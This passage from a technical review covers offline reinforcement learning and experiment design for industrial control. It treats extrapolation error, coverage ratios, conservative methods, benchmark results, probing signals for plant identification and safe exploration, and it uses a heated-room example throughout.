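where r is the recorded reward and s′ the recorded next state. The maximum covers every possible next action a′, including those that the incumbent controller never took in s′. For these actions the network can only extrapolate. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, use the standard name for the resulting mistakes, extrapolation error.

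Some extrapolated values are too high and others too low, but taking the maximum favors the high ones. Suppose ten heating levels are equally good in every state, and each estimated value has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates is then about 1.5 too high on average. Training passes this excess back to the previous step, where the next maximum adds another 1.5. With γ = 0.9, the average overestimate settles at about 14.

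The policy shifts towards the actions with the highest estimated values, which are often those with the least data. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the controller would try such an action, receive a poor reward and lower its estimate, but it can't do this when learning only from a fixed dataset.

Narrow data remains a problem for methods that first learn a dynamics model. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the problem develops in DreamerV3, which trains its policy entirely on trajectories generated by a learned model. Where the model wrongly predicts a high reward, training shifts the policy toward that reward. Without new data to correct the error, the policy keeps shifting the same way. When the policy runs in the real environment, it reaches states missing from the data. The model's predictions are poor there, which leads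 to worse actions and even less familiar states.

In a simulated maze, an agent that collected its own data reached the goal, while two offline agents trained on its records failed. Half the places on the successful agent's path had at least 650 visits in the records. The medians for the two offline agents' paths were about 55 and 37 visits.

### The coverage ratio

Coverage can be defined precisely. Let d(s, a) be the share of time that a new policy would spend in state s taking action a, usually with less weight on later steps. Let μ(s, a) be the share of the records that contain this pair. The coverage ratio is

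C = max d(s, a) / μ(s, a),

where the maximum is over all the pairs that the new policy would visit. A ratio of 100 means that some situation would be 100 times as common under the new policy as it is in the records.

Suppose the thermostat always runs the heater at 60 per cent when it is 21 °C in the room and 1 °C outside, and a new policy would run it at 40 per cent. For this state and action, d is positive and μ is zero, so the ratio has no upper bound. The same is true if the new policy chooses 59 per cent, and ten more years of records would not change either result. But if the thermostat had picked 40 per cent at random on one in 50 such occasions, and both policies reached this state equally often, the ratio for 40 per cent would be 50.

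If the data come from a deterministic controller, the ratio is therefore unbounded for any policy that acts differently from the controller in even one state the policy visits. Small errors in real actuators make the ratio finite in practice, but it can still be very large.

The ratio is a strict standard because it treats each state-action pair separately. The thermostat that reacted one step late was deterministic too, yet its records completely determined the room's linear dynamics, because assuming linearity allowed data about one heating level to inform predictions about another. A neural network also generalises between actions, but not in a way chosen to match the plant.

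### Keeping the policy near the data

The most direct remedy is to penalise departures from the recorded actions. TD3+BC, a widely used method, chooses a policy π that maximises

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²,

averaged over the recorded pairs of state s and action a. The first term rewards a high estimated value, the second keeps the policy close to the incumbent, and λ sets the balance between them.

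Other methods fit the policy to the recorded actions and give more weight to those that seem to have turned out well. Han and colleagues show that several of these methods differ mainly in how strongly they favour actions the incumbent took often. But if the incumbent always took the same action in a given state, the data contain no alternative to weight against it, and a policy that fits the data perfectly will copy the incumbent in that state.

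A second group of methods makes the value function conservative. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated values of actions that are missing from the data. EDAC trains several value functions and uses the lowest estimate. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimates the value of a state from the recorded actions alone. A setting moves this estimate from the average value of those actions towards the value of the best one. A deterministic controller takes only one action in each state, so under it the average and the best are the same.

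#### Penalties on a learned model

The third remedy is to train the policy on a learned dynamics model but reduce the reward wherever the model is uncertain. MOPO, published in 2020, uses

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where r̂ is the predicted reward, u is an estimate of the model's error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MOReL, from the same year, uses a threshold instead. If several models trained on the same data disagree by more than the threshold, the simulated run ends with a large penalty.

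Suppose three heating levels are available in some state, and the models disagree more the further a level is from the thermostat's usual 60 per cent.

| Heater power | Predicted reward | Disagreement u | Penalised reward, λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (thermostat) | −6.0 | 0.1 | −6.1 | −6.2 | −6.5 |
| 55% | −5.5 | 0.3 | −5.8 | −6.1 | −7.0 |
| 20% | −2.0 | 3.0 | −5.0 | −8.0 | −17.0 |

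With λ = 1, the policy turns the heater down to 20 per cent, based on a prediction that the models hardly agree on. With λ = 2, it makes a small change, to 55 per cent, and with λ = 5 it copies the thermostat. A MOReL threshold of 1 would rule out 20 per cent and leave 55 per cent as the best choice, while a threshold of 0.2 would leave only the thermostat's own action. We can't tell from the records which λ or threshold is right, because the heater never ran at 55 or 20 per cent in this state.

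The penalty also works only if u is large where the model is wrong, and the previous section showed that this can fail. Feng (2022), in *A cGAN Ensemble-based Uncertainty-aware Surrogate Model for Offline Model-based Optimization*, found that disagreement between the models can shrink again for inputs very far from industrial data. Feng therefore combined a penalty for disagreement with a cut-off based on the models' total predicted spread.

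### What pessimism guarantees

All these methods are forms of pessimism, and a short argument shows what it can promise. Let J(π) be the true expected reward of a policy π. Suppose the records provide a pessimistic estimate L(π) that is never above J(π) and falls short of it by at most ε(π). If the learner picks the policy π̂ with the highest L, then for every other policy π

J(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π) ≥ J(π) − ε(π).

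The learned policy is thus worse than any other policy by at most the uncertainty about that other policy. This uncertainty is small for policies that the data cover well, so the learned policy does roughly as well as the best of them.

Suppose the incumbent earns 70 with an uncertainty of 1, and a much better controller would earn 90 with an uncertainty of 40. Subtracting the uncertainty gives a guarantee of 69 for the incumbent, slightly less than the plant already earns, and only 50 for the better controller. With a deterministic incumbent and no assumptions about the plant's structure, every controller that acts differently has so much uncertainty that its guarantee is lower than the incumbent's.

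Han and colleagues prove a different bound, in which the possible loss grows with the difference between the learned policy and the one that produced the data. Their proof assumes that the recorded policy gives every action at least some minimum probability. A deterministic controller violates this assumption because it gives zero probability to every action except the one it chooses. In practice, they fit a bell-shaped distribution around the recorded actions, which gives nearby actions a positive probability even if the recorded policy never took them.

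These guarantees also concern average reward, so a policy can match the incumbent's average and still violate a limit more often, unless the reward or a separate constraint accounts for violations. A penalty based on disagreement gives a true lower bound only if it is at least as large as the error the model introduces into the reward estimate.

### Tests on conservative records

Many early benchmarks used data from policies that were still exploring, which made offline learning look easier than it would be on a plant. *NeoRL* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark with narrower data, covering simulated industrial control, building energy, share trading, sales promotion and robot movement. In most tasks, the recorded policy acted deterministically about 80 per cent of the time and with some random variation the rest of the time. In the environments with the most randomness,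 it was fully deterministic.

One study compared six offline reinforcement learning methods with plain imitation of the recorded actions on 52 tasks. In 152 of the 312 comparisons, the offline method did not beat imitation. Only CQL was significantly better overall, and only after the researchers chose its settings by testing the trained policies in the simulator. More data of the same kind brought limited gains. Five of the seven methods, counting imitation, improved when the number of recorded runs rose from 100 to 1,000, but only three improved again with 10,000.

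#### Choosing a policy without trying it

A plant owner would have to choose among the trained policies before running any of them. Qin and colleagues tested two ways of doing this with held-out records. Fitted Q evaluation learns a value function for each candidate policy. Importance sampling gives more weight to recorded runs whose actions resemble the candidate's, but it quickly runs short of data. If the recorded controller has a one-in-ten chance of choosing the candidate's action at each step, only one six-step run in a million will match the candidate throughout.

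Neither fitted Q evaluation nor importance sampling could reliably pick the best policy. CQL's average rank among ten policies and methods (1 is best) worsened from 2.19 with selection in the simulator to 4.35 with fitted Q evaluation and 4.60 with importance sampling. Imitation and the deterministic working policy now had the best average ranks, 3.33 each with fitted Q evaluation. An owner who followed the whole procedure offline would therefore have gained nothing, on average, by replacing the working policy with any of the six methods.

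#### Seven tasks with deterministic data

*NeoRL-2* (Gao, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses even narrower data. Each of its seven datasets comes from a deterministic policy of middling quality. Some tasks add delays, outside disturbances or safety limits. The fusion dataset has only 2,000 training samples, compared with 100,000 for a full-sized dataset. The table compares the recorded policy with imitation, MOPO, the best of eight offline reinforcement learning methods on each task, and a later method by Han and colleagues that adjusts the strength of its constraint during training. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to a strong policy trained with unlimited practice in the simulator.

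| Task | Recorded policy | Imitation | MOPO | Best of eight | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water pipeline | 69.3 | 68.6 | −26.3 | 82.0 | 95.2 |
| Blood glucose control | 73.9 | 75.1 | 34.6 | 74.2 | 94.9 |
| Rocket landing | 75.3 | 72.8 | −27.7 | 79.7 | 84.6 |
| Hopping robot, varying friction | 28.7 | 28.0 | 32.5 | 35.1 | 33.7 |
| Two masses on springs | 56.6 | 65.1 | 68.2 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
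| Fusion plasma | 48.8 | 55.2 | −11.6 | 59.6 | 61.8 |
| Running robot with safety limit | 73.6 | 70.2 | 23.7 | 71.2 | 67.1 |

The "best of eight" column overstates how well the methods perform, because the best method varies by task and nobody would know in advance which it was. Gao and colleagues also chose each method's settings by testing in the simulator. None of the eight methods beat the recorded policy by five points on more than three of the seven tasks. TD3+BC was the most dependable, beating the recorded policy on six tasks, but by more than five points on only two. MOPO scored worse than random actions on three tasks, and its results varied greatly between training runs.

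Some of the gains do not come from reinforcement learning. Plain imitation beat the recorded policy by 8.5 points on the two-mass task and by 6.5 on the fusion task. The two-mass task is the only one whose data came from a conventional controller, a PID loop. Because a PID loop's output depends on past errors, it may have applied different forces in similar states, which would provide some of the variation that the other datasets lack.

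Later results are better. Han and colleagues' method beat the recorded policy on six tasks, by more than nine points on five of them. It scored 512 in total, against 449 for TD3+BC and 426 for the recorded policies. Its scores on glucose control and rocket landing varied by more than ten points between training runs, but the overall improvement is substantial. Even deterministic records can therefore support better policies when the simulated system is regular enough for the network to generalise correctly. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a smaller improvement with another method, which scored 466 in total.

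On the running-robot task with a safety limit, every offline method in these studies, including the two later ones, scored below the recorded policy. The robot has to run as fast as possible, but breaking the limit ends the run with a large negative score. RAMBO, one of the eight methods, averaged −422. The recorded policy stayed within the limit, so the data contain no examples of breaking it and give no evidence of how much faster the robot can run before it does. Of the seven tasks, this one is the closest to a plant with a protective trip that has never operated.

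#### Pessimism, tuning and the source of the data

Learned models can also be used without explicit penalties. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) compares methods on the robot tasks of the original NeoRL. On two datasets for a running robot, its method scored 53.1 and 81.1 without an explicit penalty, compared with 40.1 and 62.3 for MOPO. The best penalised method scored 58.5 and 80.9. The data for these tasks include some random variation, so the result does not show that methods would work without penalties on fully deterministic records.

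These comparisons depend heavily on tuning. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained ten methods on 114 datasets in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* and found that none was best overall. Well-tuned imitation was competitive, and a version that copied only the better recorded runs came first on Atari games. The choice of settings usually mattered more than the random starting point of training, and on continuous control tasks most of the improvement from tuning came within the first 25 to 50 trials. Each trial ended with 100 test runs in the simulator, which a plant with only archived data cannot carry out.

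The ranking of methods on one kind of data was also a poor guide to their ranking on another. The average rank correlation between data sources, which included people, scripted controllers and trained policies, was about 0.17, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Since six of the seven NeoRL-2 datasets come from partly trained reinforcement learning policies, a method's success on them may be weak evidence that it would succeed on records from a PID loop.

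Even when the data come from a real device, testing policies on a learned model can hide their failures. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion*, Bao, Sonker and colleagues (2026) trained a dynamics model on about 18,000 discharges of DIII-D, a fusion device in San Diego. They replayed the real control inputs through the model to create a dataset, trained policies on it and scored them on the same model. Offline reinforcement learning followed the target profiles much more closely than imitation on all four tasks. But if the model wrongly predicts the plasma's response to an input, the training data and the test share the error, and a policy that exploits it will score well. An experiment on the device itself, such as the one in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026), avoids this weakness.

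### When the records contain more variation

The strongest case for offline learning in process control comes from Durkin and colleagues, who simulated a reactor in which making a polymer releases heat. The controller sets the temperature of the cooling jacket and the feed of a chemical that starts the reaction. A controller that is too cautious takes more than 100 hours to reach the target, while one that is too aggressive can cause a runaway reaction.

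For each of three tasks, they recorded 100 runs under PI control, each with different randomly chosen gains. They then compared imitation and IQL, with and without a correction applied while the policy was running. The correction uses a second network, ĉ(s, a), which predicts how far the temperature and polymer concentration will be from their targets. Before each action, the controller adjusts it by

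a ← a − η∇ₐĉ(s, a),

a small step in the direction that lowers the predicted error. The network's structure makes ĉ convex in the action, so its graph is bowl-shaped and the steps cannot get stuck in a false minimum. In the table, 0 is the worst PI run in the data and 100 is the best.

| Task | PI runs, average | Imitation | Imitation with correction | IQL | IQL with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
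| Start-up | 39.4 | 41.2 | 66.2 | 98.6 | 96.7 |
| Change to lower polymer concentration | 52.6 | 72.6 | 80.8 | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| Change to higher polymer concentration | 41.4 | 4.7 | 66.9 | 88.4 | 88.9 |
| Mean | 44.5 | 39.5 | 71.3 | 92.0 | 92.3 |

IQL scored more than twice as high as the average PI run. The correction greatly improved imitation but added only 0.3 points to IQL's mean, though it raised the score of IQL's worst start-up run from 72.7 to 81.1. An ordinary network predicted the tracking error much more accurately than the convex one (average error 0.47 versus 2.20) but gave worse corrections. The two networks' corrections to the coolant temperature were often in opposite directions.

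The result is consistent with what is expected of a pessimistic method. With 100 different tunings, the records contain many responses to similar conditions, and the learner can combine the best of them. IQL's mean of 92 is slightly below the best recorded run. Many of the random tunings were poor, so the comparison does not show that IQL would beat a single well-tuned PI controller. Convexity also does not ensure that the predicted error is lowest at the right action. If all the records came from one fixed tuning, they might not determine how the predicted error changes with the action, and the correction could push the action in the wrong direction. The correction reduces only a predicted tracking error and does not check whether an action would violate a limit.

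Durkin and colleagues argue that real changes between polymer grades leave varied records because operators supervise them closely and often intervene by hand. These records may well be more useful than records of steady operation. But the operators' interventions may also depend on factors missing from the log, whereas the control actions in the paper's simulated PI data do not.

#### Adding exploration

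Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the data more broadly, on 31 simulated tasks. An online agent learned by practising, and two offline agents learned from its stored experience. One could use all of that experience from the start. The other received the same batches of data in the same order as the online agent and differed from it only in its random initial weights.

Both offline agents often did worse than the online agent, although they learned from the same data. The online agent's mistakes had led it to collect the data that corrected them, but the offline agents made different mistakes. Giving the offline agents the online agent's dynamics model narrowed the gap on some tasks but did not close it. Training only on the later half of the data, collected when the online agent was more skilful, made performance worse because those data covered fewer states. Plant archives may pose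 the same problem, because they mostly record competent operation.

The researchers then collected data with an agent rewarded for visiting states where an ensemble of models disagreed. An offline agent that had all these data from the start generally did better at the task than the online agent that had collected them, and on some tasks it matched an online agent that had practised the task itself. But on two hard tasks, making a four-legged robot run and moving an object with a robot arm, agents trained only on exploration data did significantly worse than agents trained on task data, because much of the exploration was irrelevant to the task. For the running robot, data from an agent rewarded equally for exploring and for doing the task worked better than either kind alone.

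Adding a small amount of data collected with the agent's own policy also helped. When this data made up 10 per cent of the total, the offline agent largely caught up with the online agent. A schedule that added data only when the model's error on the agent's own runs was more than 1.35 times its error on the stored data needed an average of 5.7 per cent. The same share of a four-year building archive would be nearly three months of operation under the new policy. That figure excludes the regular test runs used to measure the model's error, which would also put an unproven controller in charge of a real plant.

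## How much must the plant be disturbed to learn what is missing?

When operating records lack excitation, an engineer can supply it by adding a probing signal, a small deliberate variation in the control input or the setpoint. The plant runs slightly worse during the test. Experiment design studies how to get the most information for a given loss of performance, and for a simple plant it lets engineers calculate the length of the test in advance.

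### From a condition to a quantity

The basic requirement on a probing signal is persistent excitation, the same condition the fundamental lemma places on recorded sequences. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (Hu, Zachariah and colleagues, 2025) uses the version for random signals. A signal has order n if no fixed weighted sum of n successive values, with weights not all zero, is always zero. A constant has order 1, a sine wave has order 2, and a signal set by a coin toss at every step has every order.

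This condition does not depend on the size of the signal. A coin toss that changed the heater's power by a millionth would meet it, but the effect would take more than a lifetime to measure. The information matrix measures how much can be learned from the data. For the room, with the model xₖ₊₁ = axₖ + buₖ + wₖ, its rows are (mean of x², mean of xu) and (mean of xu, mean of u²), all multiplied by N/σ_w², where N is the number of readings and σ_w is the standard deviation of the disturbance. Gevers and colleagues explain that the inverse of this matrix approaches the covariance matrix of the estimates as the record grows, provided that the true plant is among the models considered. The square roots of the covariance matrix's diagonal entries are the standard errors of a and b.

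Under the thermostat's rule, u = −0.8x, the second row is −0.8 times the first. Such a matrix has no inverse, and the standard errors of a and b are infinite. Now let u = −0.8x + d, where d is independent from step to step and has standard deviation σ_d. If s is the variance of x, the rows become (s, −0.8s) and (−0.8s, 0.64s + σ_d²), and the determinant is sσ_d². Inverting the matrix gives

standard error of b ≈ σ_w / (σ_d √N).

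The variance s has cancelled. However much the weather moves the room's temperature, only the probing signal helps to measure b.

### Nine days to measure one heater

Suppose the disturbance has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C per step and the probing signal has a standard deviation of 0.2 units of power. The standard error of b is then 2.5/√N. Reducing it to 0.05, a tenth of b's true value of 0.5, takes 2,500 readings, or nearly nine days at one reading every five minutes.

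The probing signal reduces comfort only slightly. With the signal, the room temperature follows xₖ₊₁ = 0.5xₖ + 0.5dₖ + wₖ, so its variance is (0.25σ_d² + σ_w²)/0.75. The signal raises this variance from 0.333 to 0.347, or by 4 per cent, but it raises the variance of the heater's power by 23 per cent. In a plant with valves that wear, the extra control action could be a bigger problem than the extra variation in the controlled quantity.

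The table shows other choices of signal for the same accuracy.

| Standard deviation of probing signal | Readings | Duration | Increase in temperature variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 35 days | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2,500 | 8.7 days | 4% |
| 0.4 | 625 | 2.2 days | 16% |
| 0.8 | 156 | 13 hours | 64% |

Halving the amplitude of the test signal quadruples the time needed. The added variance multiplied by the duration is the same in every row, so the owner can only choose how to spread a fixed amount of disturbance over time. During a long, gentle test, the weather, the occupants or the equipment may change, while a short, stronger test may push the plant into its limits.

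Reading the sensor every minute would not shorten the test much. As the step gets shorter, the heater's effect shrinks in proportion to the step's length, but the random disturbance shrinks only with the square root of that length. The extra readings only make up for this difference.

These formulas apply to long records. Tsiamis and colleagues distinguish them from guarantees for finite data, which hold only after a burn-in time, the minimum time needed to excite every part of the system. Before then, the matrix to be inverted may be nearly singular. The burn-in is short for one heater but can matter for a plant with hundreds of states.

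### Choosing the signal

The simplest signal is a step. An operator moves an input, waits for the plant to settle and moves it back. Anyone in the control room can read the response from a trend chart. A pseudo-random binary sequence (PRBS) switches between two levels at times that look random, but a simple digital circuit can reproduce the sequence. The engineer sets a minimum time between switches so that slow plants have time to respond.

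A binary signal has the largest variance possible within a given amplitude limit. If the heater's power may vary by at most 0.2 units either way, a signal that is always at one limit or the other has a standard deviation of 0.2. A three-level signal that spends equal time at −0.2, 0 and 0.2 has two thirds of the variance, so the nine-day test would take 13 days. A bounded random walk, which takes small random steps and turns back at the limits, eventually spends equal time at every level between them. This gives a third of the variance and a test of about 26 days, but it avoids sudden jumps in the equipment's input and covers the intermediate levels, which matters when the plant is nonlinear.

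### Spending disturbance where the task needs it

Whether nine days is too long or too short depends on what the model is for. Suppose the owner again wants the feedback gain that minimises the average of x² + 5u². The thermostat's gain of −0.8 makes this average 70 per cent higher than the minimum. If the estimate of b is wrong by one standard error, 0.05, and a − 0.8b is known from the records to be 0.5, the gain calculated from the estimate makes the average only about 1 per cent higher than the minimum.

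But suppose the owner wants to know how far a lasting change in power would move the temperature. This long-run response is b/(1 − a), and its true value is 5. After the same nine days, a has a standard error of about 0.04, which is large compared with 1 − a = 0.1. The long-run response is therefore uncertain by about half its value, and reducing the uncertainty to a tenth of its value would take roughly eight months. This is partly because the thermostat counteracts every slow change in power introduced during the test.

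Least-costly identification starts from this difference. Bombois, Gevers and colleagues proposed setting the accuracy that the control design requires, then finding the experiment that achieves it at the lowest cost. Gevers and colleagues write that this cost may be the duration of the test, the disturbance it causes or a combination of the two. The solutions are often sums of a few sine waves. These signals keep the cost low, but their order of richness can be too low for the model, which was one reason for working out the exact richness conditions described earlier.

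Application-oriented design bases the test on the controller performance required. The engineer defines the application set, which contains every model that would lead to an acceptable controller, and designs the test so that the estimated model will very probably fall inside it. If the owner of the heated room would accept a gain that performs up to 10 per cent worse than the best, b may be anywhere between about 0.35 and 0.66. A standard error of 0.075 would put the estimate in that range with about 95 per cent confidence. Achieving it takes some 1,100 readings, or just under four days.

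*On Optimal Input Design for Feed-forward Control* (2013) applies this framework to controllers that act on a measured disturbance before it reaches the output, and turns the design into an optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. The application set is harder to find for MPC. *Application Set Approximation in Optimal Input Design for Model Predictive Control* (2013) notes that the set has no explicit description, because MPC solves an optimisation problem at every step, so designers have to approximate it. *Applications Oriented Input Design in Time-Domain Through Cyclic Methods* (2014) gives a method for designing the signal directly as a sequence over time, for models that MPC will use.

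#### Task-optimal exploration

Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021), in *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems*, worked out the best that any test can do for a stable linear plant. For long tests, up to a constant factor and a logarithm, the extra cost of the resulting controller is

(σ_w²/T) · tr(H Γ⁻¹),

where T is the length of the test. Γ is the average information per step, apart from the factor 1/σ_w², so its inverse shows how uncertain the test leaves each combination of parameters. H shows how sharply the control cost rises when the design uses a wrong value for that combination. The trace, tr, adds up the products. A good test makes Γ large where H is large and ignores combinations that hardly affect the cost.

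Both matrices depend on the plant, which is still unknown. Their algorithm therefore starts with random inputs, estimates the plant and designs the best test as if the estimate were true. It then repeats the estimation and design, running each test twice as long as the last. They prove that no method can do better by more than constant and logarithmic factors. In one of their examples, all the states behave alike, but errors in one are penalized much more heavily. Compared with a test that learns all the parameters equally well, the task-optimal test reduces the extra cost by a factor that grows with the number of states. With ten states, it would reach the same result in roughly a tenth of the time.

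They also show why keeping running costs low limits what a controller can learn. The less it departs from the best rule, the less it learns about the alternatives. If its total regret over T steps is of order √T, the extra cost of the controller it finally recommends is at least of order 1/√T, whereas a dedicated test achieves order 1/T. Ignoring constants, these are 0.01 and 0.0001 after 10,000 steps. An owner who can tolerate a few days of poor control may therefore get a better controller from a short test than from a long period of cautious learning.

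The budget in this theory limits the input's average power but not the output, so a signal optimal by this standard could concentrate its power at a frequency where the plant responds strongly and swing the temperature well outside its range.

### Limits on the output during the test

Restricting the output requires some knowledge of the response the test is meant to measure. In the heated room, a signal that stays within ±0.2 units can displace the temperature by at most 0.4b degrees. That limit is 0.2 °C if b is 0.5. If the engineer knows only that b is below 2, from the heater's rating, the displacement could be almost 0.8 °C.

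Hu and colleagues deal with this by redesigning the probing signal at every step as the estimates improve. They assume a plant with one input and one output that fits an ARMAX model, a linear model that predicts the output from past outputs, inputs and disturbances. An existing linear controller with known settings keeps the loop stable. The user sets limits on the perturbation, the difference between the output with and without the probing signal.

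At each step, the method updates the model and uses it to find the range of probing signal values that would keep the next perturbation within the limits. It then applies whichever end of that range adds more information. The information is a bowl-shaped function of the signal, so it is highest at one of the ends. The resulting signal resembles a PRBS whose two levels shift with the state of the plant. If no value is allowed, the method applies no probing signal until the earlier perturbations have died away.

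The new design was tested only in simulation. The first plant ran at a setpoint of 1 under a PI controller, and the probing signal could change the input by up to 0.3. Without probing, the estimates improved very slowly, if at all. An ordinary pseudorandom binary sequence (PRBS) gave fast learning, but its perturbations often exceeded 25 per cent of the setpoint. The new design reached a similar accuracy with smaller perturbations, though tighter limits slowed the learning.

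A second plant had an input delay three samples longer, which was enough to make its dynamics recoverable without probing. Allowing a perturbation of 2 per cent of the setpoint still made the estimates converge much faster. An owner may therefore want a small test even if the plant's existing records are informative in theory.

The simulated perturbations exceeded their limits at the start of the test, and by more when the limits were tight. The method calculates the allowed range from its current model, which is least accurate in the first samples, even with an initial estimate from 200 samples without probing. This may be acceptable for a soft limit on comfort, but not for a limit that protects equipment. The limits also apply only to the perturbation, so an engineer has to leave room for the plant's ordinary disturbances as well.

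The limits must also be wide enough for the largest probing signal the user permits, to guarantee that an allowed signal always exists. For the second plant without its delay, a probing signal of up to 0.05 required limits of about 0.26, more than a quarter of the setpoint. With narrower limits, the method can still run but sometimes has to stop probing.

### How engineers test real plants

Most industrial MPC relies on dedicated tests, even at sites with years of operating records. *MPC*, a late-2000s survey of practice in refining and petrochemicals by Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou, divides a project into a pretest, the plant test, model and controller development, and commissioning. In the pretest, engineers look for sticking valves, faulty instruments and poorly tuned loops that would spoil the data. In the plant test, they move every input that the new controller may use, typically the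 setpoints of existing PID loops. Plant testing and model identification often take more than half of the project's time.

*Recent Advances and Challenges in Process Identification*, a review by Jørgensen and Lee from the early 2000s, gives a higher figure. It attributes as much as 80 to 90 per cent of the cost and time of designing a control system to identification as a whole, which includes choosing, fitting and validating the model as well as the plant test. Both figures are estimates by experienced practitioners and researchers and predate today's software, but they explain why owners would like to use archived data instead of running new tests.

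Jørgensen and Lee found that industrial tests used step or PRBS signals and almost always moved one input at a time, because engineers feared unpredictable effects. Engineers had rarely if ever tried the optimal test designs in the literature. Moving one input at a time can give an accurate model of each response but still miss what matters for controlling them together. In some distillation columns, two inputs have nearly opposite effects, and the controller's performance depends on the small difference between them. If each of these large effects is known only to within 5 per cent, even the sign of that difference may be uncertain.

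Testing several inputs at once also saves time. If their signals are uncorrelated, the same readings can show each input's effect about as accurately as if the others had been held constant. But the disturbances add up, so 21 inputs that each raised the variance of an output by 4 per cent would together raise it by 84 per cent.

Control Global's *Quicker plant testing and modeling* (2007) describes an automated plant test at Tesoro's Mandan refinery in North Dakota. The refinery's crude oil unit got an MPC system in 2001, but after about a year, changes to the process had made the models so inaccurate that operators switched most of the system off. For the retest, software moved 21 inputs, each in its own pattern, over four days, and modelling took one more day. Earlier tests had taken 21 days, not counting modelling. The account comes from a refinery engineer speaking at an event held by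 the software's supplier, and the article does not compare the quality of the old and new models.

The software could test some loops in open loop while keeping others closed, so automatic control did not have to be switched off entirely. Operators agreed on the size of each move beforehand. The engineer advised letting them block or resize moves during the test, and refitting the models every six hours to see whether the signals needed adjusting. Operators' interventions should be logged with their reasons, because a move blocked for an unrecorded reason, such as a rattling pump, can bias the estimates as it does in operating records.

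Closed-loop tests keep the product closer to specification than open-loop tests do. Tank levels are another good reason to use them, because any imbalance between inflow and outflow accumulates, which makes levels hard to keep in bounds during an open-loop test (Darby and colleagues). Some predictive controllers generate the excitation themselves while still enforcing the plant's limits. Larsson and colleagues evaluated one in 2015 on an industrial depropanizer, a column that separates propane from heavier products.

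Some engineers have tried to do without plant tests altogether. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Distillation Model-Predictive Control Projects* describes four projects that used models from physics-based simulations together with an adaptive controller. The reasons it gives include the expense of step tests and the risk of violating safety and environmental limits. With this approach, engineers still have to show that the simulation's heat losses, valve behaviour and fouling match those of the real column.

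### Why nonlinear plants need more than one test

If a plant is linear, a test near one operating point is valid everywhere, because the response to an input does not depend on the state or on the size of the change. Random inputs also eventually reveal all of the plant's dynamics. Neither is true of a nonlinear plant, so a signal can meet every condition on persistent excitation and still fail to reveal something important.

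Suppose the effect of a valve is bu + cu², where u is its deviation from the usual position. A PRBS switches u between −A and A. The term cu² equals cA² at both levels, so in the data it looks like a constant offset. A longer test or different switching times will not reveal the curvature. A binary signal can be persistently exciting of any order, but that order describes how the signal varies over time, and identifying a nonlinear plant also requires variety in amplitude. Adding a third level, at zero, reveals the curvature. Each further level lets the engineer distinguish a more complicated curve, which is why multi-level sequences and bounded random walks can be worth running even though they take longer.

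Larger input signals are not enough if the plant never reaches the relevant states. *Optimal Exploration for Model-Based RL in Nonlinear Systems* (Wagenmaker, Shi and Jamieson, 2023) illustrates this with a simulated plant that has a single state variable. The plant follows xₖ₊₁ = 0.8xₖ + uₖ + wₖ except within 0.1 of ten points along its range, where an extra effect acts. The task is to hold the state at one of these points.

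Random inputs almost never brought the state there, so the controller designed from the resulting data did not account for the effect that mattered most. A second method planned its inputs to measure all ten effects equally well and spent most of its time on the nine irrelevant ones. Neither produced a good controller. A third method calculated which parameters the task depended on and steered the state to where it could measure them. It soon found a nearly optimal controller.

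In simulations of a drone and a car, this task-driven method needed about half as many trials as the other two. For the drone, it took fewer than 20 trials to reach the same performance that the others reached in more than 40. The drone's model was essentially linear, so the gain there came from concentrating on the right parameters, not from reaching hidden regions. The method also assumes that the engineer knows the form of the nonlinear effects and needs to estimate only their sizes. Without that knowledge, a test in one region gives no assurance about another, and the owner may need a separate test in every region where the controller will work.

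Industrial plants have regions of this kind. Darby and colleagues note that when a valve is nearly fully open or fully closed, its loop loses control, and every response that depends on it changes. Models from the middle of the valve's range then no longer apply. Jørgensen and Lee describe a common remedy, which is to fit several models and switch between them, usually by improvised rules. Each model needs data from its own region.

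An MPC system that maximises output will usually run the plant close to several limits at once. In *Model Predictive Control*, an interview with McMillan and Weiner (2013), Darby therefore recommends testing near the expected limits as well as at the normal operating point, with short pretests to find suitable step sizes. The probing signal has the least room near a limit, so it must be small and the test must be long, as the table for the heater shows.

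## Do safety limits leave room for the experiments that are needed?

A test is useful only if the plant can tolerate it, and an engineer who doesn't know how the plant responds to control can't be sure of that near a limit. Researchers who work on safe exploration are optimistic that they can start with tests in a region they already trust and use the results to justify tests slightly further out.

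Every method for experimenting safely needs some knowledge from outside the data. As *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, nobody can certify a policy as safe without assuming something about the structure of the unknown dynamics. The methods differ mainly in what they assume.

### Growing a safe region

SafeOpt, an algorithm published in 2015, can apply this idea to a controller's settings. It needs no model of the plant, because each test is a trial run that produces a score for one setting. Suppose an engineer wants to retune the heater's gain, now 0.8, and scores each day of operation out of 100, with 60 as the lowest safe score. Repeated runs at 0.8 show that the score there is at least 75. If the engineer also knows that the score changes by at most 50 points per unit of gain, then every gain between 0.5 and 1.1 will score at least 60. If a run at 0.5 then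 shows that the score there is at least 80, the safe region extends down to 0.1.

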